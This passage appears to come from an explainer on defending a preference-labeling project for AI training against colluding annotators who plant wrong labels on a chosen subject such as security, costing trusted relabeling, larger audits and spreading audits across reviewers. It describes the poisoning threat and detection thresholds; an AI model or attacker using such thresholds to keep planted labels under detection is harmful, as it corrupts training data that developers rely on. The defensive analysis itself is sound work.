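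The attack on security is now the larger risk, with 38 wrong labels against a limit of five. The owner can remove the annotators' influence on that subject by having three trusted colleagues relabel all 1,000 security comparisons for $4,000. The same work would cost $15,000 at the median advertised rate for coding work, with 15 minutes per item. Spreading it among the 20 ordinary reviewers instead would give each one control of 50 security labels, ten times the limit, so this layer is worth buying only if the owner trusts the three colleagues.

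The broader attack can still add about 200 wrong labels. Doubling the audit to 30 items per annotator costs another $12,000 and reduces this to about 130, if the project discards the work of anyone with 13 or more errors. The system should divide each annotator's audits among all 20 reviewers, so that a compromised reviewer sees only one or two of an accomplice's items and can't hide more errors than that.

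The total is $88,000 before any relabeling of discarded work, less than half the price of three labels per item. These figures hold only if the auditors are nearly always right. The colluders may also choose a subject the owner hasn't thought of, so the owner should repeat the calculation for every subject on which a few dozen wrong labels could do serious harm.
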